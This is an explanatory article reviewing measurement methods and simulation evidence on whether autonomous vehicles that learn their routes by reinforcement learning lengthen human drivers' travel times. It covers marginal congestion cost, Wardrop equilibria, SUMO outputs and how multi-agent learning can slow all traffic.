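# Do connected autonomous vehicles lengthen human drivers' travel times? Measurement, simulation evidence and causes

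## How can one group of vehicles slow another down?

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) drives itself, can share data with other vehicles, and uses software to choose its route. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) has a driver who chooses the route. Mixed traffic is CAVs and HDVs sharing the same roads, and the CAV share is the percentage of vehicles that are CAVs. Many papers use "AV" for CAV and "penetration rate" for CAV share.

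Mixed traffic already exists on a small scale. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had brought its driverless service to 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later, Stumpf (2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That averages about 300 cars per city, a tiny fraction of each city's traffic, so research on larger CAV shares relies mostly on mathematical models and simulations.

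In *URB*, a set of standard tests for CAV routing on real street maps, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which 40% of drivers in St. Arnoult, a small French town, switch to autonomous mode and let an algorithm pick their routes. They list as an open question how this affects the remaining drivers, including whether they arrive later than they did when everybody chose their own route.

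A car that changes from HDV to CAV can affect the traffic around it in three ways. It may take a different route. It may drive differently on the same route, for example by keeping a longer or shorter gap to the car ahead. It may also cover more distance, because a car that needs no driver can travel empty. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data described in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

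Some of these effects can lengthen travel times while others shorten them, and a before-and-after comparison would not separate them. Akman and colleagues therefore hold two of them constant. In their simulations, CAVs and human drivers drive the same way, and each vehicle repeats the same trip at the same time every day. Any change in travel time then comes from route choice.

### The cost of one more car

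Congestion is an externality, a harm that one traveller's choice imposes on others and that the traveller does not bear. Suppose, as a constructed example, that a road takes 10 + n/50 minutes to drive when n cars use it. The trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road and 18 minutes with 400 cars. One more car delays each of the other 400 drivers by 0.02 minutes, a little over a second. None of them would notice, but together they lose 400 × 0.02 = 8 minutes.

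Those 8 minutes are the marginal cost of the extra car, meaning the total time that all other vehicles lose because it is on the road. Its driver experiences only a trip of about 18 minutes, but total travel time rises by about 26 minutes, 18 in the new car and 8 in the others.

In general, the marginal cost is the number of cars on the road multiplied by the slope of the travel-time curve. Yi and Wei (2026) use this formula in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*. On the example road, the slope is always 1/50 of a minute per car, so the marginal cost rises only because an extra car delays more people. An extra car adds a total of 2 minutes to the others' travel times when 100 cars are on the road and 8 minutes when there are 400.

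Traffic models often assume a curve that does become steeper. In the standard formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, the delay from congestion grows with a power of the traffic flow, so the total delay that one more car adds for the others equals the exponent times the delay each driver suffers. The example road has an exponent of 1, so both figures are 8 minutes. With an exponent of 4, a car that lost 8 minutes to congestion would delay the other cars by a total of 32 minutes.

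This arithmetic is the same no matter who chooses the route. If 160 of the 400 cars become CAVs and stay on the road, the trip still takes 18 minutes and the other 240 drivers lose no time. But if software sends another 50 CAVs from elsewhere onto the same road, the trip takes 19 minutes, and each of the 240 drivers loses a minute. Traffic speeds up on the roads those 50 CAVs left, so some human drivers there save time. Whether HDVs lose time as a group depends on how many of them use each road and how sharply traffic on each road slows as it fills.

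### User equilibrium and system optimum

Understanding what CAVs change requires knowing how traffic divides among roads without them. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, uses the example of ten thousand people who choose between two routes. If they all take the first route, it becomes congested, and some drivers switch to the second. Drivers keep switching until both routes take equally long, unless one is so slow that nobody wants it even when the other carries all the traffic.

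The British researcher John Glen Wardrop gave this end point its usual formulation in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), which considered two criteria by which traffic might divide among alternative routes. Under one, all the routes in use take the same time, and a single car on any unused route would take longer. Researchers now call this pattern the user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. Under the other, called the system optimum, the average journey time is as low as possible, and so is the total travel time over all vehicles. Wardrop thought the user equilibrium quite likely in practice, because traffic would tend to settle where no driver gains from a new route. The system optimum was the most efficient pattern, but Wardrop gave no reason to expect drivers to find it unaided.

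The two patterns differ because drivers ignore their marginal cost. On the example road, a driver counts the 18-minute trip but not the total of 8 minutes it adds to other drivers' trips. A driver trying to keep everyone's total travel time low would count 26 minutes for that road and would prefer a 20-minute detour that delayed nobody. At the system optimum, a driver's own travel time plus marginal cost is equal on all roads in use, so some people must accept a longer trip than they could have had. Yi and Wei note that a toll equal to the marginal cost would make selfish drivers choose the efficient pattern, if every driver pays it.

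In *Wardrop Equilibria*, an encyclopedia entry, Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) give a proof that total travel time in the user equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum for any street layout, if travel time on every road rises linearly with traffic. If travel time can rise arbitrarily steeply, there is no limit. These are worst cases, and in Wardrop's own hypothetical example with three routes, the efficient pattern had only a small advantage.

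In a user equilibrium, no driver can shorten their trip by changing route alone. This condition doesn't cover what happens when 40% of the cars change routes together. Their new routes could bring traffic closer to the system optimum and reduce total travel time. They could also move congestion onto the roads that human drivers use, or slow both groups down.

Real traffic only roughly resembles a user equilibrium. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul by GPS for 8 to 13 weeks and found that most did not take the shortest path. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018) compared travellers' routes with the quickest routes under different assumptions. About 28% of the observed routes fully matched the quickest route at user equilibrium, against 18% for the system optimum. However, 28% also matched the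 quickest route on empty roads, so the match is weak evidence that these travellers had adjusted to congestion. A real city may therefore have more quick routes that drivers have overlooked and CAVs could use than a simulated city whose human drivers have already learned good routes.

### How drivers learn their routes

User equilibrium describes where traffic might end up. Simulations also need a rule for how people get there, and most build one from repeated commuting. In the experiments of Akman and colleagues, each simulated driver has four possible routes and an expected travel time for each, which at the start is the time the route would take on empty roads. Every day the driver takes the route with the lowest expected time. After the trip, the driver's expectation for that route changes:

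new expectation = 0.8 × old expectation + 0.2 × today's time

Suppose a driver expects 15 minutes on the usual route and 16.5 minutes on the best alternative. Then the usual route becomes busier and takes 20 minutes. The new expectation is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 minutes, so the driver takes the same route again. After another 20-minute trip, the expectation rises to 16.8 minutes, and the driver tries the alternative the next day.

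The driver updates the expected travel time only for the route just driven. The expectation for the old route stays at 16.8 minutes until the driver returns to it, even if the congestion there disappears the next morning. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024), another simulation study of mixed traffic, also assumes that people learn from their own trips and have no information about travel times elsewhere.

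The idea of averaging old and new travel times dates back to Horowitz (1984). In *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights from the movements of real vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, during the evening peak in spring 2022. They estimated a weight of about 0.024 on the newest day, and almost all commuters appeared to have a weight below 0.1. An old expectation loses half its influence after about 28 updates with a weight of 0.024, compared with about three with a weight of 0.2.

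The comparison is rough, because the Ann Arbor estimate rests on three pairs of starting points and destinations, and Wu and colleagues assume that commuters learn the latest travel times on all their routes, including those they did not drive. Still, the comparison suggests that real commuters adjust more slowly than simulated ones. If so, they could take weeks to respond when CAVs change the traffic on their usual road.

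Wu and colleagues also applied their model to a laboratory experiment in which people chose routes repeatedly. The model fitted well when participants had only their own experience to guide them, and much worse when they received information during the trip and could still change route. Drivers who get live traffic information from navigation apps are closer to the second situation, which the simple rule leaves out.

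### How software learns its routes

A CAV could follow a fixed instruction, such as "take the route that would be quickest on empty roads". Many studies of CAV routing instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, called the reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For a vehicle that should arrive quickly, the reward can be the negative of its travel time, so a 15-minute trip gets −15, which is higher than the −18 for an 18-minute trip.

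The program learns a policy, which is a rule that turns the information available before departure into a choice of route or a probability for each route. In the simulations of Akman and colleagues, a CAV has data on the routes taken by vehicles that left earlier that day, while human drivers have only their expectations from past trips.

An episode is one simulated day of commuting. All vehicles choose their routes, the simulator calculates how long each trip takes, and the learning vehicles update their policies before the next day begins. Human drivers learn in a similar way, but the designer of a CAV fleet chooses its reward, which may include the travel time of the whole fleet or of all traffic in the city. CAVs also take far longer to learn. Akman and colleagues train theirs for 6,000 episodes, which would be 24 years of commuting at 250 working days a year. The training therefore has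 to take place largely in a simulator. During training, the simulated human drivers stop learning and keep the habits they formed before the CAVs arrived.

When many vehicles learn this way at once, the method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Each vehicle's travel time then depends on what all the others are trying out that day.

These experiments usually use SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator whose development began at the German Aerospace Center in 2000. It moves each vehicle along its own route, with lane changes, right-of-way rules and traffic lights. Travel times result from simulated cars slowing down behind one another and queueing at junctions, rather than from a formula for a whole road such as 10 + n/50.

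SUMO is deterministic unless the user adds randomness, so the same choices produce the same travel times. This allows a comparison that would be impossible in a real city. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulate a day of traffic, remove a single CAV, and run the day again with every other vehicle keeping its route and departure time. They then add up the differences in the other vehicles' travel times to get the marginal cost of that one CAV. This method works on a street network too complicated for the calculation that gave 8 minutes on the single road.

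## How is the time lost by human drivers measured?

A human driver loses time to CAVs if a trip takes longer than it would have taken without them. Researchers can observe only one of these two travel times, so every measure compares it with an estimate of the other. The estimate can come from the driver's own trips before deployment, a simulation of the same day with only human drivers, or a simulation with one CAV fewer. Whether a study finds a loss in the same traffic can depend on which of these it uses.

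### What counts as travel time

Most of these studies take their raw numbers from a traffic simulator. SUMO's *TripInfo* output has one entry per vehicle, written when the vehicle arrives. The entry includes the length of the route and the duration, which is the time the vehicle took to complete it. It lists the departure delay, the time the vehicle had to wait before it could start, separately. If a car waits four minutes to enter a full road and then drives for six, its duration is six minutes, although its passenger arrives ten minutes after the planned start. A study that averages only durations will therefore miss part of the lost time when congestion reaches the places where trips begin.

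Vehicles that are still driving when the simulation stops get no entry unless the user changes a setting, and the averages in SUMO's *Statistic Output* also cover only arrived vehicles by default. These averages therefore understate travel times, and the error grows as congestion worsens. If nine cars arrive after 10 minutes each and a tenth car is still stuck after 60 minutes, when the simulation ends, the reported average is 10 minutes, but the true average is at least 15.

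SUMO also records time loss, which is the time a vehicle loses by driving below its ideal speed, including slowdowns at junctions. This does not measure harm from CAVs, because vehicles have plenty of time loss even in a city with no CAVs. Also, a driver whom congestion pushes onto a long, empty detour may have almost no time loss, despite arriving later than before.

### Before, during and after deployment

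The Urban Routing Benchmark (*URB*) averages travel times over three periods. The pre-deployment average, t_pre, covers the last 50 days on which all drivers are human. The training average, t_train, covers the days on which CAVs try out routes and learn from the results. The testing average, t_test, covers the days after that, when CAVs stop experimenting and follow what they have learned. *URB* also reports separate averages for CAVs (t_CAV) and human-driven vehicles (t_HDV).

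A comparison of t_test with t_pre shows whether traffic as a whole ended up slower. It leaves out whatever drivers went through in between, which the training cost c captures:

c = average, over drivers and training days, of (travel time that day − the same driver's average over the last 50 days before deployment)

If a driver averaged 6 minutes before deployment and then needs 9, 8, 7 and 6 minutes on four training days, the extra times are 3, 2, 1 and 0 minutes, and c is 1.5 minutes per day. Since c is a daily average, the total time lost also depends on how long training lasts. Half a minute a day over 6,000 simulated days adds up to 50 hours per driver. People would lose this time only if the CAVs learned on real streets, so when the CAVs learn in a simulator, c measures the time that drivers would have lost each day on real streets.

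For all drivers together, c equals t_train − t_pre, as long as both cover the same days. Comparing each driver with their own past changes c only when it is calculated for one group, such as the people who still drive themselves.

*URB* also has a win rate, the percentage of repeated runs in which the CAVs' learned routes are faster on average than the human drivers' choices. The win rate measures how well the learning method works, so a fleet that saves each CAV one second can have a win rate of 100% whether it delays each HDV by a minute or not at all.

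Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, the published version of *Social impact of CAVs*, work with ratios. They simulate 1,000 drivers who choose between two routes, turn some of them into CAVs on day 200, and compare average times over days 101–200 ("before") with days 301–400 ("after"):

- CAV advantage = HDV time after ÷ CAV time after
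- effect of changing to CAV = HDV time before ÷ CAV time after
- effect of remaining HDV = HDV time before ÷ HDV time after

Suppose trips took 15 minutes before CAVs were introduced, and now take 18 minutes in an HDV and 16 in a CAV. The CAV advantage is 1.13, so the CAV is faster. But the effect of changing is 0.94 and the effect of remaining HDV is 0.83, so both groups are worse off than before. CAVs can be faster than human drivers whether everyone loses time, everyone gains, or one group gains at the other's expense. Only the effect of remaining HDV directly measures the change for people who keep driving.

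Jamróz and colleagues also calculate that effect using perceived travel time. Each simulated driver has a fixed personal preference for or against each route, expressed in minutes and added to the actual time. If congestion pushes a driver from a favourite road to a disliked one where the trip takes just as long, perceived time rises even though actual time does not. In their main experiments, the actual and perceived effects were usually very similar, so actual time seems an acceptable measure in that model, though the strength of drivers' preferences is an assumption.

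### Speed and mileage as clues to the cause

Drivers can lose time by travelling farther or more slowly, so *URB* tracks changes in both mean mileage and mean speed. A 3 km trip at 30 km/h takes 6 minutes. If it later takes 7, the driver may have taken a detour that lengthened the trip to 3.5 km at the same speed, or driven the same 3 km at about 26 km/h, which suggests congestion. For small changes, the percentage change in time is roughly the percentage change in distance minus the percentage change in speed, so 5% more distance at a 3% lower speed makes a trip about 8% longer in time.

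Speed can fall without any congestion, for example when a driver leaves a main road for an empty side street with a lower speed limit. SUMO's time loss helps distinguish the two cases, since it grows in a queue but stays small on an empty slow street. Averaging the speeds of different cars can also give the wrong travel time. If one car drives 6 km at 30 km/h and another drives 6 km at 60 km/h, the trips take 12 and 6 minutes, an average of 9. The average of the two speeds is 45 km/h, which would imply a trip of 8 minutes. To get the correct average travel time, the speed must be calculated as total distance divided by total time, here 40 km/h.

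Averages over all traffic can mix two causes of lost time, longer routes and lower speeds. For example, CAVs may take detours at full speed while human drivers sit in queues on their usual roads. In the 2026 experiments of Psarou and colleagues, human drivers keep choosing routes at random with the same fixed probabilities after CAVs arrive. The distance they drive therefore varies only by chance from day to day, so any lasting loss of time must come from lower speed.

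### Who is in the average?

The obvious measure of human drivers' loss, their new average travel time minus the old average for all drivers, can show a loss even when no trip takes longer. Suppose four of ten human drivers have 5-minute trips and six have 7-minute trips, for an average of 6.2 minutes. If the four with short trips switch to CAVs and every trip takes as long as before, the average for HDVs becomes 7 minutes. Human drivers then seem to have lost 0.8 minutes each, and the CAVs, at 5 minutes, seem to have gained 1.2.

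This is a composition effect, an apparent change in a group's average caused by who is in the group. It can also hide a real loss. If the six drivers with long trips switch instead, and each of the four remaining drivers loses half a minute, the HDV average is 5.5 minutes, which looks like a gain of 0.7 minutes when compared with 6.2.

The ratios reported by Jamróz and colleagues could in principle contain this error. As *Social impact of CAVs* explains, the average before the switch covers all 1,000 drivers, while the average afterwards covers only those who still drive. (The perceived times cover the same people in both periods.) The error should be small in their model, because everyone travels between the same two points and the program assigns tastes at random, so those who switch resemble those who don't. Trips on a real street map differ much more in length, so this kind of comparison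 needs more care there.

The remedy is to compare the same drivers before and after. Psarou and colleagues do this in 2026 with the relative travel-time change:

relative change = (time before − time after) ÷ time before

A positive value means time saved and a negative value means time lost, the opposite of the sign convention for c. In the example where nothing changed, the value is zero for all ten drivers and for each group. For the people who became CAV passengers, "before" is their travel time when they drove themselves.

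Averaging drivers' percentage changes in travel time gives short trips more weight than adding up the minutes does. If one driver saves 1 minute on a 5-minute trip (20%) and another loses 4 minutes on a 40-minute trip (10%), the average is a 5% saving, even though the two drivers lost 3 minutes in total. The average percentage describes how a typical driver's trip changed, while the total minutes measure how much time the group lost.

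### Removing one vehicle

The rerun method of Psarou and colleagues, which repeats a simulated day without one CAV and leaves all other route choices unchanged, gives the marginal cost as a formula:

marginal cost of a CAV = sum, over all other vehicles, of (travel time with the CAV present − travel time with the CAV removed)

Researchers call this kind of comparison counterfactual because it uses a day that didn't happen, one with a CAV removed. The time differences go in a table with one row for each affected vehicle and one column for each CAV removed. The sum of a column is that CAV's marginal cost, the total time it adds to the affected vehicles' trips.

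*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) contains part of such a table. Ten CAVs and twelve human drivers choose between a short road on which they must give way and a slightly longer one with priority. The entries below are for three of the CAVs, in seconds, with the signs reversed so that a positive number is a delay.

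| Vehicle delayed | Delay caused by CAV 1 | Delay caused by CAV 3 | Delay caused by CAV 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| CAV 3 | 21 | – | 9.6 |
| CAV 5 | 0 | 1.2 | – |

CAV 3 is on the short road and has to let the other two pass. CAV 5 starts later than CAV 3 but still delays it by 9.6 seconds, which could not happen on a single road where cars queue in order of arrival. CAV 3 delays CAV 5 by only 1.2 seconds. A formula based on the number of cars on a road would not capture these differences, because it treats all cars on the road alike.

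The rerun also has to use the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's random events. With a different seed, identical route choices can produce different travel times, and this variation could hide the effect of removing one car.

Papers define lost time differently. One version in the 2025 paper counts only delays to other CAVs, and another counts delays to all drivers. The 2025 formula also compresses each time difference to between −1 and 1 before adding, so a very long delay counts little more than a moderate one. The 2026 formula adds the uncompressed differences for both CAVs and HDVs. Measuring harm to human drivers would require adding only the rows for HDVs. Psarou and colleagues quote an older definition of marginal travel time as an extra traveller's contribution to the total time on a road, including the traveller's own trip. By this definition, a car that takes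 18 minutes and delays others by a total of 8 minutes has a marginal travel time of 26 minutes instead of 8.

Automation harms others if a CAV delays them more than the human driver it replaced did. A positive marginal cost doesn't show this by itself, since a human driver on the same busy road has one too. The method can measure the difference by subtracting the marginal cost on the human driver's route from the marginal cost on the CAV's route. The day without the vehicle is the same whichever route the vehicle would have taken, so it cancels out. If a CAV delays others by 9 minutes on its new route and would have delayed them by 6 on its predecessor's route, the switch has added 3 minutes.

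Adding up the marginal delay from each CAV also gives the wrong figure for a whole fleet's effect. Suppose a road takes 10 + 8 × (n/400)⁴ minutes with n cars on it, and 50 CAVs join 400 HDVs. The trip lengthens from 18 to 22.8 minutes, so each human driver loses 4.8 minutes. Removing a single CAV would save each driver 0.114 minutes, and 50 times that is 5.7 minutes. The sum is too high because it treats every CAV as if it were removed from the fully congested road, when each removal would ease congestion and the next would therefore save less time.

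The rerun covers only one day, so other drivers do not react to the missing car. If it stayed away for good, some might move onto the road it has freed. Calculating every marginal cost also takes a lot of computing. With 400 CAVs and 10,000 training days, Psarou and colleagues would need four million additional simulations, although these can run in parallel. They use the marginal cost mainly as part of the CAVs' reward.

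### The choice of baseline

Each baseline measures a different effect, so the time lost depends on which one is used. On an example road, a trip takes 10 + n/50 minutes, where n is the number of vehicles using it. At first, 400 human drivers use the road, and the trip takes 18 minutes. A year later, 25 more human drivers have moved to the area and use the road, and software has sent 50 CAVs onto it from elsewhere. The trip now takes 19.5 minutes.

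| Baseline | Question | Answer on the example road |
|---|---|---|
| The same drivers before deployment | How much longer do they travel than they used to? | 1.5 minutes each |
| The same day with only human drivers | How much of that comes from the CAVs? | 1 minute each |
| The same day with one CAV removed | How much time does this one vehicle cost all others? | About 9.5 minutes in total |

A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything that changed in the meantime, including the new residents. Simulations that repeat the same trips every day avoid most of this problem, because only the CAVs differ between before and after, provided that the human drivers had already settled into stable habits. If they were still finding better routes when the CAVs arrived, part of any later change may come from that learning or its interruption. A second simulation, run for the same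 number of days with only human drivers, would show how much. A city can't repeat the same period without CAVs for its actual drivers, so it would have to estimate the result from streets or periods without CAVs.

The baseline before CAVs are deployed also limits which results are possible. In the small network with the priority road, all 22 human drivers learn to take the short road, which is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum, so CAVs can at best leave the total travel time unchanged. An increase therefore shows that the CAVs learned badly, but it is weak evidence about networks where human drivers leave room for improvement.

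Jamróz and colleagues calculate an optimality gap, the average travel time minus the lowest average that any division of the traffic could achieve. They also calculate an equity gap, the standard deviation of travel times across all drivers on a given day (a measure of how far individual times lie from the average). Their two-route example shows that one gap can shrink while the other grows. The short route takes 5 × (1 + (n/500)²) minutes when n drivers use it, and the long one takes 15 × (1 + (n/800)²). If 1,000 drivers reach the user equilibrium, about 755 take the short route and everybody needs 16.4 minutes, so the equity gap is zero. At the system optimum, about 600 take the short route and need 12.2 minutes, while 400 take the long one and need almost 19. The average falls to 14.8 minutes, so the optimality gap shrinks from 1.6 minutes to zero, but the equity gap rises to 3.2 minutes.

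Neither gap shows who is on the slow route. If the 400 on it are CAV passengers, human drivers gain from the change, but if they are human drivers, they each lose more than two minutes while the city's average improves. The optimality gap is also hard to calculate for anything but a very small example, since 1,000 vehicles with four routes each have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of routes.

### Losers behind the average

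Even a correct average for all human drivers can hide differences between trips. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and turned 377 of them into CAVs. The drivers travelled between two starting points and two destinations, with three routes for each of the four combinations. The study tested six objectives for the CAVs, from minimising their own travel time to deliberately delaying human drivers. Under every objective, human drivers on some combinations lost time, while those on others saw no change or gained time.

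When each CAV minimised only its own time, human drivers were on average 0.70% slower than before, although traffic as a whole was 0.96% faster. The figure for all traffic hides this delay, and even the human average can hide larger delays for some drivers. The 0.70% may also be slightly off. If the earlier average covers all 1,200 drivers, including those who later switched to CAVs, part of the difference could come from averaging over a different group, since trips on an empty road took between 0.7 and 3.2 minutes depending on the route. Comparisons between the six objectives are more reliable because the same people switched to CAVs each time.

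Reporting by origin and destination works well in Csömör, where hundreds of drivers share each combination. In the two real networks that Psarou and colleagues simulate, it comes close to reporting on individuals. Ingolstadt, in Germany, has 1,035 vehicles and 306 combinations of origin and destination, or about three vehicles for each. Provins, in France, has 523 vehicles and 517 combinations. With so few trips behind each number, chance plays a larger part, and the drivers who lose the most time in a single run may mostly have been unlucky. A driver's loss is better evidence if it recurs in every run.

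Spread also matters because the mean alone doesn't show how much travel times vary. People who have to be at work at nine must plan for bad days, so more variation can leave them worse off even if their average time stays the same. In Csömör, human travel times sometimes varied less after CAVs had learned to shorten their own trips. This happened on the combination that Akman and colleagues examined most closely, at least until the human drivers began to adapt.

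### Repeated runs

Learning by trial and error involves chance, so the same experiment can end with different routes each time. Researchers therefore repeat it and report how much the results vary between runs. This is different from the variation between drivers. In the network with the priority road, human drivers' trips averaged 70.3 seconds under one of the learning methods, with a standard deviation of 28.6 seconds. The standard deviation mostly reflects differences between drivers' trip times and does not mean that the average is uncertain by 28.6 seconds.

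For Ingolstadt with a 40% CAV share and CAVs that minimise only their own time, Psarou and colleagues report a relative change of −1.66% for HDVs (standard deviation 0.19 across three runs) and +0.50% for all vehicles (standard deviation 0.41). If the results of such runs follow a bell curve, three runs give a 95% confidence interval of about −2.1% to −1.2% for HDVs and −0.5% to +1.5% for all vehicles. The human drivers' loss is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but the improvement for all vehicles could be due to chance.

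Jamróz and colleagues repeated their main experiment ten times for selected CAV shares and compared the "before" and "after" results within each run. This removes differences between runs that are unrelated to CAVs. Changes as large as the ones they found would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Some reported improvements are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In another experiment, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues simulated 111 vehicles in St. Arnoult, ten of them CAVs, and added the marginal cost to the CAVs' reward. Total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, or about a twentieth of a second per vehicle. With the ordinary reward, the total varied by about 16 seconds between repeated runs.

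## Why can vehicles that learn at the same time make everyone slower?

A CAV that learns by trial and error finds out that a route is slow by driving it, and on those days it may also hold up other vehicles. If only one CAV is learning, the rest of the traffic barely changes from day to day, so it can tell which route is quicker after a few trials of each. If ten are learning, the result of each trial also depends on what the other nine are trying that day. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary because the same choice in the same situation gives different results over time.

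Vehicles that learn at the same time can make everyone slower, even on roads where no vehicle could gain at another's expense. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* with 22 vehicles and two roads, a case small enough to find the best solution by hand.

### Two roads and two stable patterns

This is the small network with the priority road, where vehicles on the short road must give way at a junction to those from the slightly longer one. All 22 drivers are human for the first 200 days, and they learn from their own travel times until they stop changing routes.

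Traffic can settle into two patterns. If everyone takes the short road, nobody has to give way, and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long road, the average is 65.9 seconds. This slower pattern is also stable, because a driver who returned to the short road alone would have to wait at the junction while the others passed. Both patterns are user equilibria, and the faster one is also the system optimum.

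After day 200, some human drivers switch to CAVs, whose reward depends only on their own travel time. The CAVs drive like the humans they replaced and have data on how many earlier vehicles took each road. In the main experiments, the remaining human drivers keep to the road they have learned.

A single CAV learning on its own causes no problem. Psarou and colleagues tried three standard learning algorithms, and each soon led the CAV to choose the same road as the human driver it had replaced. Its trials on the other road barely affected the human drivers. Their warning therefore doesn't apply to a lone CAV in otherwise unchanging traffic.

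Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) studied the same network in a follow-up paper, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*. They checked all 1,024 ways of dividing ten CAVs between the two roads while the twelve human drivers stay on the short one. Putting all ten CAVs on the short road is the only arrangement in which no CAV can save time by switching alone. This arrangement is also the system optimum, so any slowdown here comes from a failure to learn, not a conflict of interest.

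### How one vehicle's trials mislead another

A constructed example with three CAVs, A, B and C, shows how learning can fail. Each takes 53 seconds on the short road if it doesn't have to give way, and 66 seconds on the long road. If A takes the long road and B takes the short one, A reaches the junction just before B and delays it by 21 seconds. B can delay C in the same way, but neither delays A.

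The short road is always better for A, but at first A tries both. Suppose B drives the short road on ten days, and A happens to be on the long road on seven of them. B's average for the short road is then 53 + 0.7 × 21 = 67.7 seconds. That is more than 66, so on this evidence B reasonably switches to the long road.

Meanwhile, A has learned to stay on the short road. B would now need only 53 seconds there, but its estimate stays at 67.7 seconds until it tries the short road again. Until then, B's daily trips on the long road delay C, and C's estimates become inaccurate for the same reason.

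In this example, the CAVs can only learn reliably one after another. B gets consistent results only after A has settled on a road, and C gets them only after B has settled. With ten CAVs, this chain can be longer. In the simulated network, cars that leave later can also delay a CAV. The CAV has no data on those cars when it chooses its road, so part of its travel time looks random.

These trials can delay human drivers, who take no part in them. Whenever a CAV tries the long road, drivers on the short road may have to stop at the junction to let it pass, and the drivers behind them then have to wait too.

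### Independent and central training

Psarou and colleagues tested seven algorithms on ten CAVs. The algorithms differ in what each CAV learns and whether the CAVs pool their data during training.

In independent Q-learning (IQL), each CAV estimates the reward for each route in each situation. It usually takes the route with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, then moves the estimate towards the reward it received. The simulated human drivers learn in a similar way, but without the random trials or the data on earlier vehicles. IQL treats the other CAVs as part of the environment. It normally stores past trips and learns from them repeatedly, which is efficient as long as the environment stays the same. When other vehicles are learning too, many of the stored trips reflect traffic conditions that no longer exist. B, for instance, would go on learning from the seven days on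 which A delayed it.

Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts the probability of choosing each route. A second part of the program, called the critic, predicts the reward, and if a trip goes better than predicted, the chosen route becomes more likely. IPPO limits how much the probabilities can change in one update, so each CAV's behaviour changes slowly enough for the others to adjust. It also discards trips after learning from them, so no CAV learns from long-outdated traffic. However, learning in small steps takes many days. IPPO can also get stuck in a poor but stable pattern, such as everyone taking the long road, because the first CAV to switch roads loses time.

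Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) takes the same small steps, but its critic has data on all the CAVs during training. If B needs 74 seconds on the short road because A was on the long one, the critic can attribute the delay to A's choice instead of the short road. After training, each CAV chooses a route using only its own information. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. It makes past trips easier to interpret, but the CAVs still interfere with each other while they try out routes.

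QMIX, which is also trained centrally, learns a value for each CAV's choice and combines these into one group value that can never fall when one CAV's value rises. Each CAV can then pick its own best option, and together these choices have the highest group value. This restriction causes trouble when the same choice can be good or bad depending on what others do. This happens at the give-way junction, where the long road works well if everyone uses it and badly if only some do. Value decomposition networks (VDN) are even more restrictive because they add up the individual values.

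The last two algorithms, ISAC and MASAC, are independent and central versions of soft actor-critic. Both add a bonus for varied choices to the reward, so that a CAV does not commit to a route too early. If the bonus is large compared with the difference in travel time between the roads, a CAV's choices can stay close to random.

Psarou and colleagues ran the training for 8,000 episodes, or 32 years of commuting. Only two of the seven algorithms found the right road.

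| Algorithm | Training | Trips it normally learns from | Found the right road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Independent | Stored | No |
| ISAC | Independent | Stored | No |
| IPPO | Independent | Recent only | Yes |
| VDN | Central | Stored | No |
| QMIX | Central | Stored | No |
| MASAC | Central | Stored | No |
| MAPPO | Central | Recent only | Yes |

Central training did not determine which algorithms succeeded, since IPPO succeeded without it and three others failed with it. Both successful algorithms make small updates and learn only from recent trips, which fits the explanation that outdated experience misleads the CAVs. This evidence is weak, though, because the algorithms also differ in other ways and their performance can depend heavily on settings such as update size.

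### How much time the vehicles lost

The losses depended strongly on the learning algorithm. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the average travel time of all 22 vehicles started at 53.1 seconds in the better pattern. With ten CAVs, it rose 35% to 71.8 seconds under ISAC but only to 54.0 seconds under MAPPO.

The ISAC result is slower than the 65.9 seconds drivers need when they all take the long road. The CAVs trained with the unsuccessful algorithms split about evenly between the two roads, as if choosing at random. On this network, a split is worse than either stable pattern because vehicles have to give way only when both roads are in use.

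The 35% would not carry over to an ordinary commute. These trips last about a minute and contain one critical junction, so waiting there takes up a large part of the trip. On a 20-minute trip, the same 19-second wait would add less than 2%, though a driver might pass several such junctions.

When traffic started in the worse pattern, with everyone on the long road, even the successful algorithms took about 1,000 episodes, or four years of commuting, to return the CAVs to it. They took much longer when traffic started in the better pattern. The right of way probably explains the difference. Vehicles on the long road don't have to stop for a CAV that is trying the short one, so their travel times stay fairly steady while others experiment. On the short road, each trial by another CAV can cause a delay.

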